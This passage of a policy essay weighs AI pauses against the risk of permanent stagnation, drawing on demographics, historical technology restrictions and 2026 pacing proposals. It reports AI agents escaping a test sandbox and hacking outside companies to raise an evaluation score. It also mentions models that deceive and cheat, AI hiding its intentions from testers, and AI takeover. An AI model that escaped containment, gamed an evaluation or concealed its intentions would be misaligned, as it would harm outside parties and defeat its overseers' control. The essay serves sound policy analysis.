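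These figures change the earlier calculation about delay, which treated a frozen future as worth nothing. It found that a delay that cut AI risk from 20 percent to 10 was worthwhile if the chance of a permanent freeze was below 11 percent. If humanity has a 50 percent chance of recovering from a freeze and then launches AI at the same 10 percent risk, that limit doubles to 22 percent. If the chance of recovery is 91 percent, there is no limit, because even a delay that was certain to cause stagnation would leave an 82 percent chance of survival, against 80 percent for launching today.

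That result assumes that the safety research survives the stagnation. If the recovered civilization had to start again at a 20 percent risk, its overall chance would be only 73 percent, and launching today would have been better. MacAskill points out in the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future that the risk that builds up during stagnation is purely additional, since people still face every later danger once growth resumes. Being able to try again is therefore a reason for caution only if the next try is likely to be safer.

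Recovery also offers little to people alive today, most of whom would die before a stagnation of average length ended, even in the optimistic example.

### Whether the population would grow back

If growth stops because there are too few researchers, the obvious way to restart it is for people to have larger families again. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, find no precedent for this. In 27 countries with good records, the average number of children women have over their lifetimes fell below 1.9 among women born since 1950. It has not risen above 2 again in any of them, although some of their governments have tried to support parents. But these countries went through similar social changes at about the same time, so their record is much better evidence about the next fifty years than about the next five hundred.

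Geruso and Spears also cite a forecast by the demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, who give a 90 percent chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300. Spread evenly over the period, the remaining 10 percent comes to about 0.04 percent a year. If recovery depended entirely on larger families and the extinction risk were 0.1 percent a year, growth would restart before extinction only a little over a quarter of the time. The 1 percent in the first example looks too high unless there are other ways to recover or the chance rises later.

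Meanwhile, the risk of extinction could increase. If every country settled at the 2020 American fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, yearly births would fall from about 140 million to 10 million by 2445. The world last had so few births around 800 BCE. Geruso and Spears doubt that so small a population could reliably sustain a complex economy, and they worry that it might not survive a disaster that a larger one would.

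The economist Robin Hanson is more confident that the population will eventually recover. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he expects economic decline and a pause in innovation to begin in about forty years and last several centuries, until insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, repopulate the world. Resisting new technology normally puts such groups at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage would be very small while nobody was inventing any. Jones also lists selection for high-fertility groups among the reasons his model is not a forecast. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) thinks MacAskill takes this caveat too lightly.

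Geruso and Spears share MacAskill's doubt that such groups can keep having large families and keep their children in the group. In populations with fewer than three children per woman, differences between groups raise the average by only about 4 percent. That would raise a fertility rate of 1.66 to 1.73, still well below replacement. In one simulation they cite, even a group with consistently high fertility takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. At an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving that long.

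Governments would have little economic reason to speed up a recovery. MacAskill notes that a country that raised its birth rate would wait hundreds of years for the resulting technology to make it richer. A larger population also wouldn't necessarily produce more research. If the groups that repopulate the world distrust science, eight billion of them might discover less than one billion people who value it.

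### Values and rulers that discourage change

A stagnant society may also lose interest in growing. Thiel and Andreessen both expect people to turn on one another when growth stops, and *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about MacAskill's book, adds that such fighting slows growth further. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, raises a related worry about a proposal for humanity to spend a long period working out its values before doing anything irreversible. If that meant restricting physical progress, people might become less rational and less capable of moral progress, which could leave them worse at working out their values.

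Values like these can last a long time. Before the twelfth century, the largest libraries in the Islamic world held hundreds of thousands of books, while the largest in Western Europe held fewer than a thousand. Science in the Islamic world then slowed, though historians disagree about when and how much. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 copies of books, while European presses printed about a billion.

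The slowdown didn't end progress everywhere, because Europe was outside it. MacAskill expects that after a future slowdown, cultures would keep changing over thousands of years until one emerged that restarted growth. Recovery is much more likely if there are many separate societies. If 20 of them each had an independent 0.05 percent chance of restarting growth in a given year, the combined chance would be about 1 percent. If they shared one culture and succeeded or failed together, it would stay at 0.05 percent. With an annual extinction risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of eventual recovery would be 91 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second.

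It is unclear how separate the world's cultures would be. Schliesser notes that MacAskill himself writes of a "single global culture", and criticises him for paying little attention to the institutions that keep cultures diverse. MacAskill's example of an open intellectual age, China's Hundred Schools of Thought, coincided with the Warring States period, when no empire could impose one set of ideas. A politically divided world may therefore be more likely to recover, but rivalry between armed states also makes a catastrophic war more likely.

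A world government could block recovery everywhere at once, as Thiel fears. MacAskill thinks AGI could make values permanent, but that a stagnant world wouldn't have AGI, because with AGI it wouldn't be stagnating. This was more reassuring in 2022 than it is now, because a world that stagnated today would already have AI systems that can help a government watch its citizens, even if those systems aren't good enough to keep the economy growing. The government would still need people to maintain its computers and power stations for centuries, and each generation might be smaller than the last.

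### Skills, coal and past recoveries

Tasmania began a long technological decline after rising seas cut it off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. What We Owe The Future quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who says the islanders' bone tools had vanished by about 3,500 years ago. The islanders also stopped eating fish, and they reacted with disgust when Captain Cook's men offered them some in 1777. People who no longer want to fish are unlikely to reinvent fishing.

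Written records would help a modern society recover. MacAskill counts at least 230,000 libraries in the few countries that have no defence pact with a nuclear power, and thinks knowledge of industrial processes would very likely survive even a collapse of civilization. This knowledge would give survivors an advantage over the societies of the Americas in 1500, which had farmed for thousands of years without coming close to industrial technology. But some skills are hard to learn from books. If the last engineers who had run a chip factory died without training anyone, their successors would have to repeat a lot of trial and error.

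Survivors of a collapse would also need fuel. The easily mined coal near the surface held about 7,800 exajoules in 2010. The world used about 7,400 exajoules from fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980, so there is roughly enough to industrialise once more. Charcoal might not be an adequate substitute, because the first steam engines were inefficient and people improved them while using them to mine coal. A civilization that had only stagnated would still have its solar panels and power stations and could do without this coal. If it burned the coal anyway, a later collapse would be much harder to recover from. MacAskill gives this as a reason to leave the coal in the ground.

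Some historical cases are encouraging. Hiroshima had more people by 1955 than before the bomb. By one set of World Bank figures, world output has fallen six times since 1960 and passed its old peak within two years each time. In the century after the Black Death, European wages more than doubled. But the city of Rome, which had about a million people until roughly AD 200, didn't regain that number until the 1930s, although London had passed a million more than a century earlier.

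Except for the one after Rome's decline, these recoveries followed sudden shocks, after which people could go back to what they had been doing. In a stagnation caused by small families and scarce ideas, the causes would remain. The Black Death left each survivor with more land, but losing half the world's researchers would not make discoveries any easier for the rest.

However, research might never stop completely. Brink Lindsey, a writer for the Niskanen Center think tank, distinguishes economic stagnation from an end to technological progress, and expects at least a few new inventions to keep appearing. Schliesser adds that the next leap in productivity needn't have the same causes as the scientific and industrial revolutions. AI could be one cause. Unless people had banned it, a world short of researchers would have good reason to keep working on machines that could replace them, even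 if the work went slowly.

### The safe stasis fallacy

*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay that builds on an argument by Lewis Anslow, claims that society keeps changing after technology stops advancing, so it is a mistake to assume that a stagnant civilization would stay as it is until somebody restarts it. When people campaigned against nuclear power, demand for electricity kept growing, and power companies met it by burning more coal, which the campaigners hadn't asked for. Similarly, if companies stopped improving AI, people would still use existing systems to spread disinformation and automate jobs, and society would lose the extra productivity that could have paid for help such as a universal basic income.

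The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect. Reactors would have replaced something more harmful, but as one commenter on the essay pointed out, AI art doesn't replace harmful artists. Another commenter, who had worked in regulation in both industries, said public hostility was why nuclear power became so safe. But the general point doesn't depend on the comparison, because populations can shrink and skills can disappear while technology stands still.

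The essay describes the choice of whether to speed up AI as a tradeoff between two sets of risks. It does not conclude that AI should go faster, and it accepts that someone who agrees with it might still want to shut AI development down. In the formula above, social change could raise the chance that growth restarts as well as lower it, and a society that never changed would never recover.

### AI catastrophes that leave survivors

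Civilization might also recover from some AI catastrophes. If criminals used AI to design a virus that killed 99 percent of people, about 80 million would remain. MacAskill thinks survivors of a disaster on that scale could probably rebuild, partly because they would have seeds from modern crops and know that farming works.

Unlike a virus, an AI system that had taken control and aimed to keep it would try to stop survivors from rebuilding. People might regain control if the system broke down or rival systems fought each other, but they would be depending on the failure of something more capable than themselves. A dictator who used AI to stay in power would also obstruct recovery, though perhaps not for as long if the AI still needed human help.

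Even survivors who rebuilt after a collapse would have reason to worry about another. MacAskill gives an example in which people think there is a 90 percent chance that they live in a fairly safe world, where civilization has a 1 percent chance of collapsing in the century after it reaches today's technology. They think there is a 10 percent chance that they live in a dangerous world, where the chance of collapse is 40 percent. Overall, they put the chance of collapse at about 5 percent. If civilization does collapse, they probably live in the dangerous world, and their estimate of the chance that it will collapse again after rebuilding rises to 33 percent. The same reasoning applies to a civilization that has stagnated once and wonders whether it will do so again.

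Stagnation and an AI catastrophe therefore differ only in degree, unless the AI catastrophe is extinction. Suppose humanity would recover from one in five AI catastrophes, so that each reduces its chance of a good future by 80 percent on average. Suppose also that a stagnant civilization has a 0.1 percent chance of going extinct each year. If its yearly chance of recovering is 1 percent, stagnation reduces the chance of a good future by 9 percent, and the AI catastrophe is about nine times as bad. If the yearly chance of recovering is 0.1 percent, the reduction is 50 percent, and the AI catastrophe is only 1.6 times as bad. At 0.01 percent, stagnation is slightly worse than the AI catastrophe.

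In all of these figures, any recovery counts as a complete success. MacAskill and Hanson both expect a recovered civilization to have quite different values from today's, and Hanson is horrified by the prospect. If such a civilization were worth only half as much as one that had never stagnated, the loss from even the shortest of these stagnations would be about 55 percent.

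## Whether an AI pause could become permanent

A stagnant world would have good reason to build AI, but a worldwide ban could prevent it. Many opponents of a pause fear that one meant to last a year or two would never end. Even a delay that halved a 20 percent risk of AI catastrophe wouldn't be worthwhile if it had more than about an 11 percent chance of causing a freeze from which humanity never recovered.

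Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. In the last, a short moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments keep extending it without ever making it permanent. In several others, the pause stops too little because work moves underground, to less cautious countries or to the military, or because governments sign an agreement and cheat. Such a pause is unlikely to prevent superintelligence forever, so these dangers can't simply be added together.

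Other items on the list could also prolong a pause. If chips and algorithms kept improving while training stopped, developers could build far more capable systems as soon as the pause ended, which would be a reason to extend it. A pause could also cause a recession, leaving people more pessimistic about the future and more willing to fight over what they have.

Bostrom also worries that people will decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one. *AI pause the case for ASAP* gives two reasons to start early: stopping takes time, and pausing now would greatly raise the chance of pausing again, which is the opposite of what Bostrom fears. But if each pause makes the next one easier, that should worry anyone who fears a permanent freeze.

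In the 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would legally delay advanced AI by more than ten extra years, with no fixed end date. That estimate includes restrictions that end after 15 years, so the chance of a permanent pause should be lower. In an earlier interview discussed in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Bostrom said that never building AGI would be tragic, but he thought that outcome unlikely.

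### How a temporary halt could harden

Suppose a government pauses AI and creates an agency to decide when development can resume. Officials would be blamed for approving a system that killed people, but not for rejecting one that would have cured Alzheimer's disease, because nobody could name the patients who would have recovered. They would therefore have a strong reason to keep refusing.

American nuclear regulation is a partial precedent for a pause that becomes permanent. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then gave the regulatory role to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote nuclear power and approved no new plants between 1978 and 2012. In 2024, Congress told the commission to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Construction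 was also held back because electricity demand grew more slowly than power companies had expected and borrowing became expensive.

Companies might also come to support a pause. Each has to keep spending money on new models because its rivals do. If a law stopped them all, the companies already selling AI would save that money and keep their customers, and licences that only they hold would keep newcomers out. Barnett also expects a pause to draw support from people who fear for their jobs or prefer the world as it is. But companies with weaker models would want a chance to catch up, and chipmakers would want to sell the hardware for the next round of training.

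A worldwide pause would need inspectors, who would probably also advise on whether inspections were still necessary. Bodies that control technology do sometimes close. Western governments used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and they closed it in 1994, about two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Most of its members then helped set up a looser successor. CoCom lost its purpose when its adversary disappeared, but the case for AI inspections could persist because people would still know how to build dangerous AI.

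The inspectors' job would also get harder. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in 25 years. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given result, which in computer vision has halved about every nine months. If both trends continued, the fall to $1 million would take only about six years. Small groups, or even individuals sharing ideas online, can make much of the algorithmic progress. Barnett therefore thinks that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, much like the world government that Thiel fears, and that the distrust it created could persist after the pause ended.

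### A standard that no system can meet

A government might agree to lift the pause once a company proves its system is safe. Barnett doubts that any company could prove this within decades, perhaps centuries, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination.

Strict standards are statistically hard to meet, even for a system that hides nothing. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, they would need about three million tests without a failure. They also can't safely run the most important test, which is giving the system a real chance to take over. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in an interview summarised by Tom Reed, expects AI to change significantly once it is better than its human supervisors, which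 is where existing experiments stop being informative.

How strict the safety standard is can matter more than how fast research goes. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The risk falls to 0.1 percent after about 50 years, but takes about 116 to reach one in a million. If research can never remove the last tenth of a percentage point, a regulator who insists on one in a million will never lift the pause, even if everyone agrees the system is much safer than it was.

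People might also keep postponing the launch because it frightens them. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to swim but won't step into the cold water. An ordinary discount rate could explain the swimmer's delay only if it were about 50 percent a minute. The people in charge of the launch could likewise think "not today" each time a new launch date arrives.

He adds that something similar could happen without any inconsistency if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Each group would prefer to wait decades, and by then another group with its own reasons to wait would have replaced it. But his basic model doesn't support an endless delay of this kind. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people with 60 years left to live should launch once it reaches about 13 percent. If every later group also has 60 years left, they all share that threshold, so one of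 them eventually launches.

### The end of the boom

A pause could also do lasting damage if investors leave and don't come back. Wolajacy argues that only two forces drive AI progress, Moore's law and rising investment. Moore's law works over the long run and depends on the general progress of civilization, while short-run progress comes from investment, which depends on momentum, the price of debt and the mood of the market. Wolajacy thinks AI progress looks exponential only because investment keeps growing, and that the pattern disappears after adjusting for spending. If a pause broke the momentum of investment, only Moore's law would still drive progress.

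Even on this account, the winter should end. If spending on training fell by 99 percent and never recovered, developers could train at today's scale again once computing became 100 times cheaper. That would take about 17 years if the price of computing halved every two and a half years, or about eight years after a 90 percent fall in spending. AI research has already been through two winters, beginning in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and money returned after each.

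A third AI winter could be worse, because AI companies now buy so many advanced chips that chipmakers might cut their research if the orders stopped. Sustaining Moore's law already took far more researchers than it once did. If the number of researchers worldwide were also shrinking, chips might stop improving before AI became affordable again. So wolajacy's winter would last forever only if something else also went wrong, such as the general stagnation in premise 1.

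Skilled teams would be hard to replace after a long pause. When the United States resumed building reactors after a long gap, two new units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because of inexperience. If AI researchers spent fifteen years in other jobs, their published papers and models would remain, but much of what they know about running very large training runs probably isn't written down.

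A pause on training needn't close the industry, however. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary argument on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause says that people could keep using the AI they already have. Companies would then still have revenue and a reason to keep their engineers. Shareholders who had paid for rapid growth would lose money, which could start a crash, but a product with hundreds of millions of users is a much better basis for a recovery than any AI product sold in 1990.

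### Would people forget?

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand. She compares people who hold it to someone who is on fire and doesn't want the flames put out, in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she says, people probably won't forget about it. She also thinks those who hold this fear assume that today's society is much more capable of acting than any future one, so that it would be worth huge sacrifices to make the decision ourselves.

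This is a good answer to wolajacy, because investors would remember how much money AI made, and one successful company could bring the rest back. It is less convincing for a pause imposed by regulators or treaties. Several European governments have closed nuclear reactors even though Europeans know what reactors are for. To end a ban, the people who want the benefit have to defeat those who can block it, and the strength of the two sides matters more than whether people remember the benefit.

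Grace also writes that the stakes of overregulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it. That follows if overregulation delays AI by a few years. On a longtermist view, a permanent freeze could be nearly as bad as extinction, so her comparison depends on whether she is right that people would resume development.

### What happened to earlier restrictions

Other technologies offer some evidence about which restrictions last.

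| Restriction | What happened | Cost of the work | Rivalry | Benefit given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Most resumed after February 1975 | Low | Strong, between laboratories | Very large |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, October 2014 | Resumed in December 2017, suspended again in May 2025 | Low | Weak | Disputed |
| New US nuclear plants, stricter rules from the 1970s | No approvals from 1978 to 2012 | Billions of dollars | Weak | Large, but other fuels could replace it |
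| Civilian supersonic flight over US land, 1973 | President ordered repeal in June 2025 | Billions of dollars | Strong at first | Small |
| New genetically modified crops in the EU, 1998 | Approvals resumed in 2004, but farmers still grow very little | Moderate | Moderate, through trade | Moderate, but farms could import |
| Human reproductive cloning, late 1990s | Many countries still ban it | Low | Almost none | Small |

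In July 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years. By 1982 patients could get insulin made by engineered bacteria.

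The biologists who called this halt wanted to do the experiments themselves, and they had asked for a meeting to reconsider it. They could also make the work safer immediately, for example by using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. AI researchers don't yet have a comparable way to make their work safer.

Gain-of-function research can make a virus more contagious or more deadly. The US government stopped funding some of it in 2014 and resumed three years later under a new review process. In 2025, after a pandemic that many people blamed on a laboratory, an executive order again suspended funding for dangerous research of this kind. Ending a pause therefore does not rule out another one.

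The Asilomar conference ended a halt within months, but Europe's halt on genetically modified crops lasted years and only partly ended. EU governments approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Approvals resumed under pressure from the United States, Canada and Argentina, which had complained to the World Trade Organization. Most European governments still didn't want the crops grown in their own countries, and European farmers still grow only one kind of modified maize commercially, mostly in Spain, while feeding their animals imported modified soybeans.

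Barnett cites Germany as an example of a pause that became permanent. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the government suspended for three months its plan to keep reactors running longer. By that summer parliament had voted to close them all, and the last three shut in April 2023. This precedent is less alarming than it looks because an earlier government had already planned to abandon nuclear power, and the moratorium revived that policy.

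Recombinant DNA is the closest match to AI in rivalry and benefit, and its pause was the shortest. Frontier AI is more like nuclear power in cost. A government can find a reactor or a giant data centre and switch it off, whereas gene splicing needed only a modest laboratory. Human cloning has little in common with AI except the horror it provokes. The ban on it survives partly because hardly anyone would gain much by breaking it, and a country that cloned people wouldn't become richer or stronger than its neighbours.

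The restrictions that lasted for decades were on technologies that had substitutes. People could burn gas, import soybeans, fly more slowly or have children in the usual way. If superintelligence were banned, the substitute would be the AI people already have. Keeping today's models in use would make a pause much less painful, but also easier to leave in place.

None of these restrictions stopped a technology everywhere. France built dozens of reactors after orders in America stopped, and American farmers planted the crops that Europeans refused. An AI pause could become permanent only if every country able to build AI held back.

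Nuclear testing is a better precedent for that. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped their tests in 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In 1963 the three signed a treaty against testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and they have kept to it for more than sixty years. Rivals can evidently maintain a ban for decades, but this one allowed them to keep improving their weapons by testing underground. France and China never signed, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

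### Whether competition would end it

Competition makes a permanent freeze less likely. Barnett points out that governments can't even get rid of tax havens, though they would collectively gain from it. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than a tax haven does, perhaps becoming richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. Bostrom also thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, unless a single developer dominated the field or an international body could choose the launch date.

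How likely competition is to end a pause depends on who has agreed to stop. If a leading company pauses alone, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. Bostrom thinks one is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He considers a tightly enforced international ban the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

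Voluntary agreements are fragile even between a few people. Irving told Reed that fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders might be able to slow frontier AI substantially. Suppose a pause lasts only while all eight of its leaders keep to it, and each has a 1 percent chance of abandoning it in any year. The pause then has about a 45 percent chance of lasting ten years. If each leader has a 5 percent chance of abandoning it, that chance falls below 2 percent.

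Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks algorithmic progress could limit how long any restraint lasts, especially between countries that don't trust each other. Governments can watch large data centres, and the supply chain for advanced chips is very narrow, but algorithmic research is much harder to monitor. As algorithms improve, any computing power the agreement fails to control becomes more useful.

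This makes a permanent freeze less likely, but it also makes a pause less useful for safety. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination. If he is right, the pauses that would improve safety most are also the most likely to become permanent. A pause by one company would carry little risk of a permanent freeze, but it might last only a few months.

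*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global pause that does what its advocates want will probably never exist, and that if it did, the institutions enforcing it would make permanent tyranny too likely. The second objection adds less the more confident someone is of the first. If an effective global pause has only a 5 percent chance of happening, it can add at most five percentage points to the chance of a permanent freeze, however hard it would be to end.

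Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, accepts many of these worries, including that international restraint would concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian countries. He still wants governments to start "building the brakes", so that people can stop AI development if the evidence gets worse. He argues that opponents who admit humanity might sometimes need to slow down to survive, but reject any means of doing so, are in effect planning to die in those cases. He also thinks even limited or temporary success at slowing down could make a significant difference.

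### Conditions for ending a pause

Whether a pause becomes permanent may depend on what its designers decide before it begins. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops further progress, from "green-lighting", which lets developers continue once a system is safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to organise because countries that jointly evaluate a system may have to share its algorithms, and the country that owns them might refuse. Governments could agree to stop now and decide later how to let development resume, but if they never agreed on how to resume, the pause would become permanent without anyone having chosen this.

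*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. The company would resume training if others didn't follow. During the pause, its researchers would work on alignment and products, which would keep the team together and the company earning money. The company would also choose its own definition of a pause, which is easier than negotiating one that fits every company.

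This condition deals with two of the routes to a permanent freeze, scattered teams and a pause that nobody knows how to end. But it ends a pause only if other developers don't join. If every major developer joined, they would need another rule for when to resume. Irving himself notes that companies find conditional promises hard to act on, because the evidence about what rivals are doing is ambiguous.

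In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Someone who shares that estimate can accept a much higher risk of a permanent freeze. A delay that cut the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 25 percent would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a permanent freeze was below a third, even if a frozen future were worth nothing.

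Lifland also makes the pause depend on what others do. He wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and the two countries to then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race, he wants development to resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. His plan, like Irving's, includes a clear way to end the pause if talks fail, but if they succeed, the two countries would still have to decide what counts as safe enough to end the slowdown.

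Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that they also suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition to superintelligence. Even if this plan worked, it would take at least a generation, because the first of the geniuses would need about twenty years to grow up and train.

Other campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence outright. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now and not wait for another warning shot. A prohibition can still come with conditions for lifting it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban until there was both strong public support for developing superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably.

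Those exit conditions are real but vague. A few respected dissenters could deny that a consensus exists, and the public might never support building something that experts had spent twenty years calling deadly. A numerical standard would be clearer, though testers would have to agree on how to measure the risk.

An expiry date is the most obvious safeguard against a pause becoming permanent. Suppose governments review a pause treaty every five years, and they are so divided that any motion has only a 30 percent chance of passing. The treaty has a 24 percent chance of surviving four reviews if it continues unless they vote to end it, but less than a 1 percent chance if it lapses unless they vote to renew it.

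An expiry date on an AI pause can't stop governments from renewing it if they still want it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its members agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Developers would also know when to have their chips ready, and if they all started enormous training runs on the same day, the end of the pause could be more dangerous than its beginning.

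## Policies meant to avoid both stagnation and catastrophe

Among people who want neither full speed nor a halt, the most discussed policy by late 2026 was *pacing*, which means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it "flattening the curve" of AI progress. Developers would adjust their speed to how well institutions can cope. Leicht complains that nobody knows what this means in practice, so opponents attack things that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

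### Amodei's plan

Pacing gained support in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. Altman said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities. Researchers at leading AI companies also signed an open letter about pacing. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, identifies three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, full automation would be dangerous, and building the option to slow down is a good response.

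In September Amodei argued for slowing AI development. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. He also feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. His plan starts with giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult, and governments would seek an agreement with China.

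In November Amodei added an outline for legislation that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

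Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how much time such measures would gain. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) does the same for the group's own proposal, a limit on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
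| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion" | 1 year |

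Delaying a training run by six weeks results in a net delay of a few days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime and the run starts with better methods. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model. The estimates for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

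Part of the training delay's purpose is to prevent theft, since thieves can't steal a model before it exists, and counting days doesn't capture this benefit. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's defence that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This defence describes how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, but doesn't show how much time the rest of the world gains.

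None of these measures lasts long enough to contribute much to stagnation or background risk. The people who lose most are those who die during the delay when AI could have saved them.

### What the extra time is for

Critics of delay often ask what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei agrees that there was no good answer in 2023, when studying the alignment of existing models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those behaviours directly. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth" rests on similar reasoning.

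The year of delay is more useful if the research works quickly. Among people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it loses only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts careful work can make the risks very small but doesn't really argue for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for future ones. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, and calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous".

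Advocates of delay give different reasons for it, and these require different amounts of time. Anthropic thought it could make useful security improvements in six weeks. Hardening society in Altman's sense, for example by repairing vulnerable software, might take a few years and needs no breakthrough in alignment. Aligning superintelligence could take much longer, and nobody can say how long. An accelerationist could reasonably support a delay for security improvements but oppose one for aligning superintelligence.

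### Whether companies would keep to it

Every company might prefer a world in which all of them slow down, yet each gains by racing, whatever the others do. Outside evaluators could reassure rivals that a company is keeping its word. Amodei compares them with bank supervisors, but *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that the comparison fails because the government can punish a bank. Karpf also notes that Amodei's worries didn't lead Anthropic to delay its stock market listing.

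rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, pointed out in late September that companies had endorsed pacing and then released stronger models. Anthropic's later delay is a partial answer, though a small one. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the companies may be sincere but thinks a slowdown would also suit them strategically, because they need time to deal with "overhangs" that their own rapid progress has created. A policy can serve both the companies and everyone else, but these companies shouldn't be the only judges of how long it lasts.

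### A negotiated slowdown

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If America slowed down alone for that long, it would probably lose its lead. He proposes keeping export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China.

Lifland expects the safety work to take longer than any American lead would last, so he thinks Amodei relies too much on a domestic slowdown and too little on an international agreement. Larsen and Dean would use the year gained from their cap on computing power to put a lasting international agreement in place, because they don't expect the cap alone to be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

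A negotiated pause on AI development would address AI risk more fully than any company's promises. It would also delay cures for patients, and it might become permanent. Both drawbacks are smaller if people can keep using existing AI and negotiators agree in advance on the conditions for ending the pause.

Governments' first reactions were discouraging. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported in September that President Trump had refused to slow down because he wanted to stay ahead of China, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's government called the proposals fearmongering. Later that autumn the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. Reporting accidents is much easier than agreeing to give up an advantage, but two governments that wanted a slowdown would need such a channel.

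### Should accelerationists want pacing?

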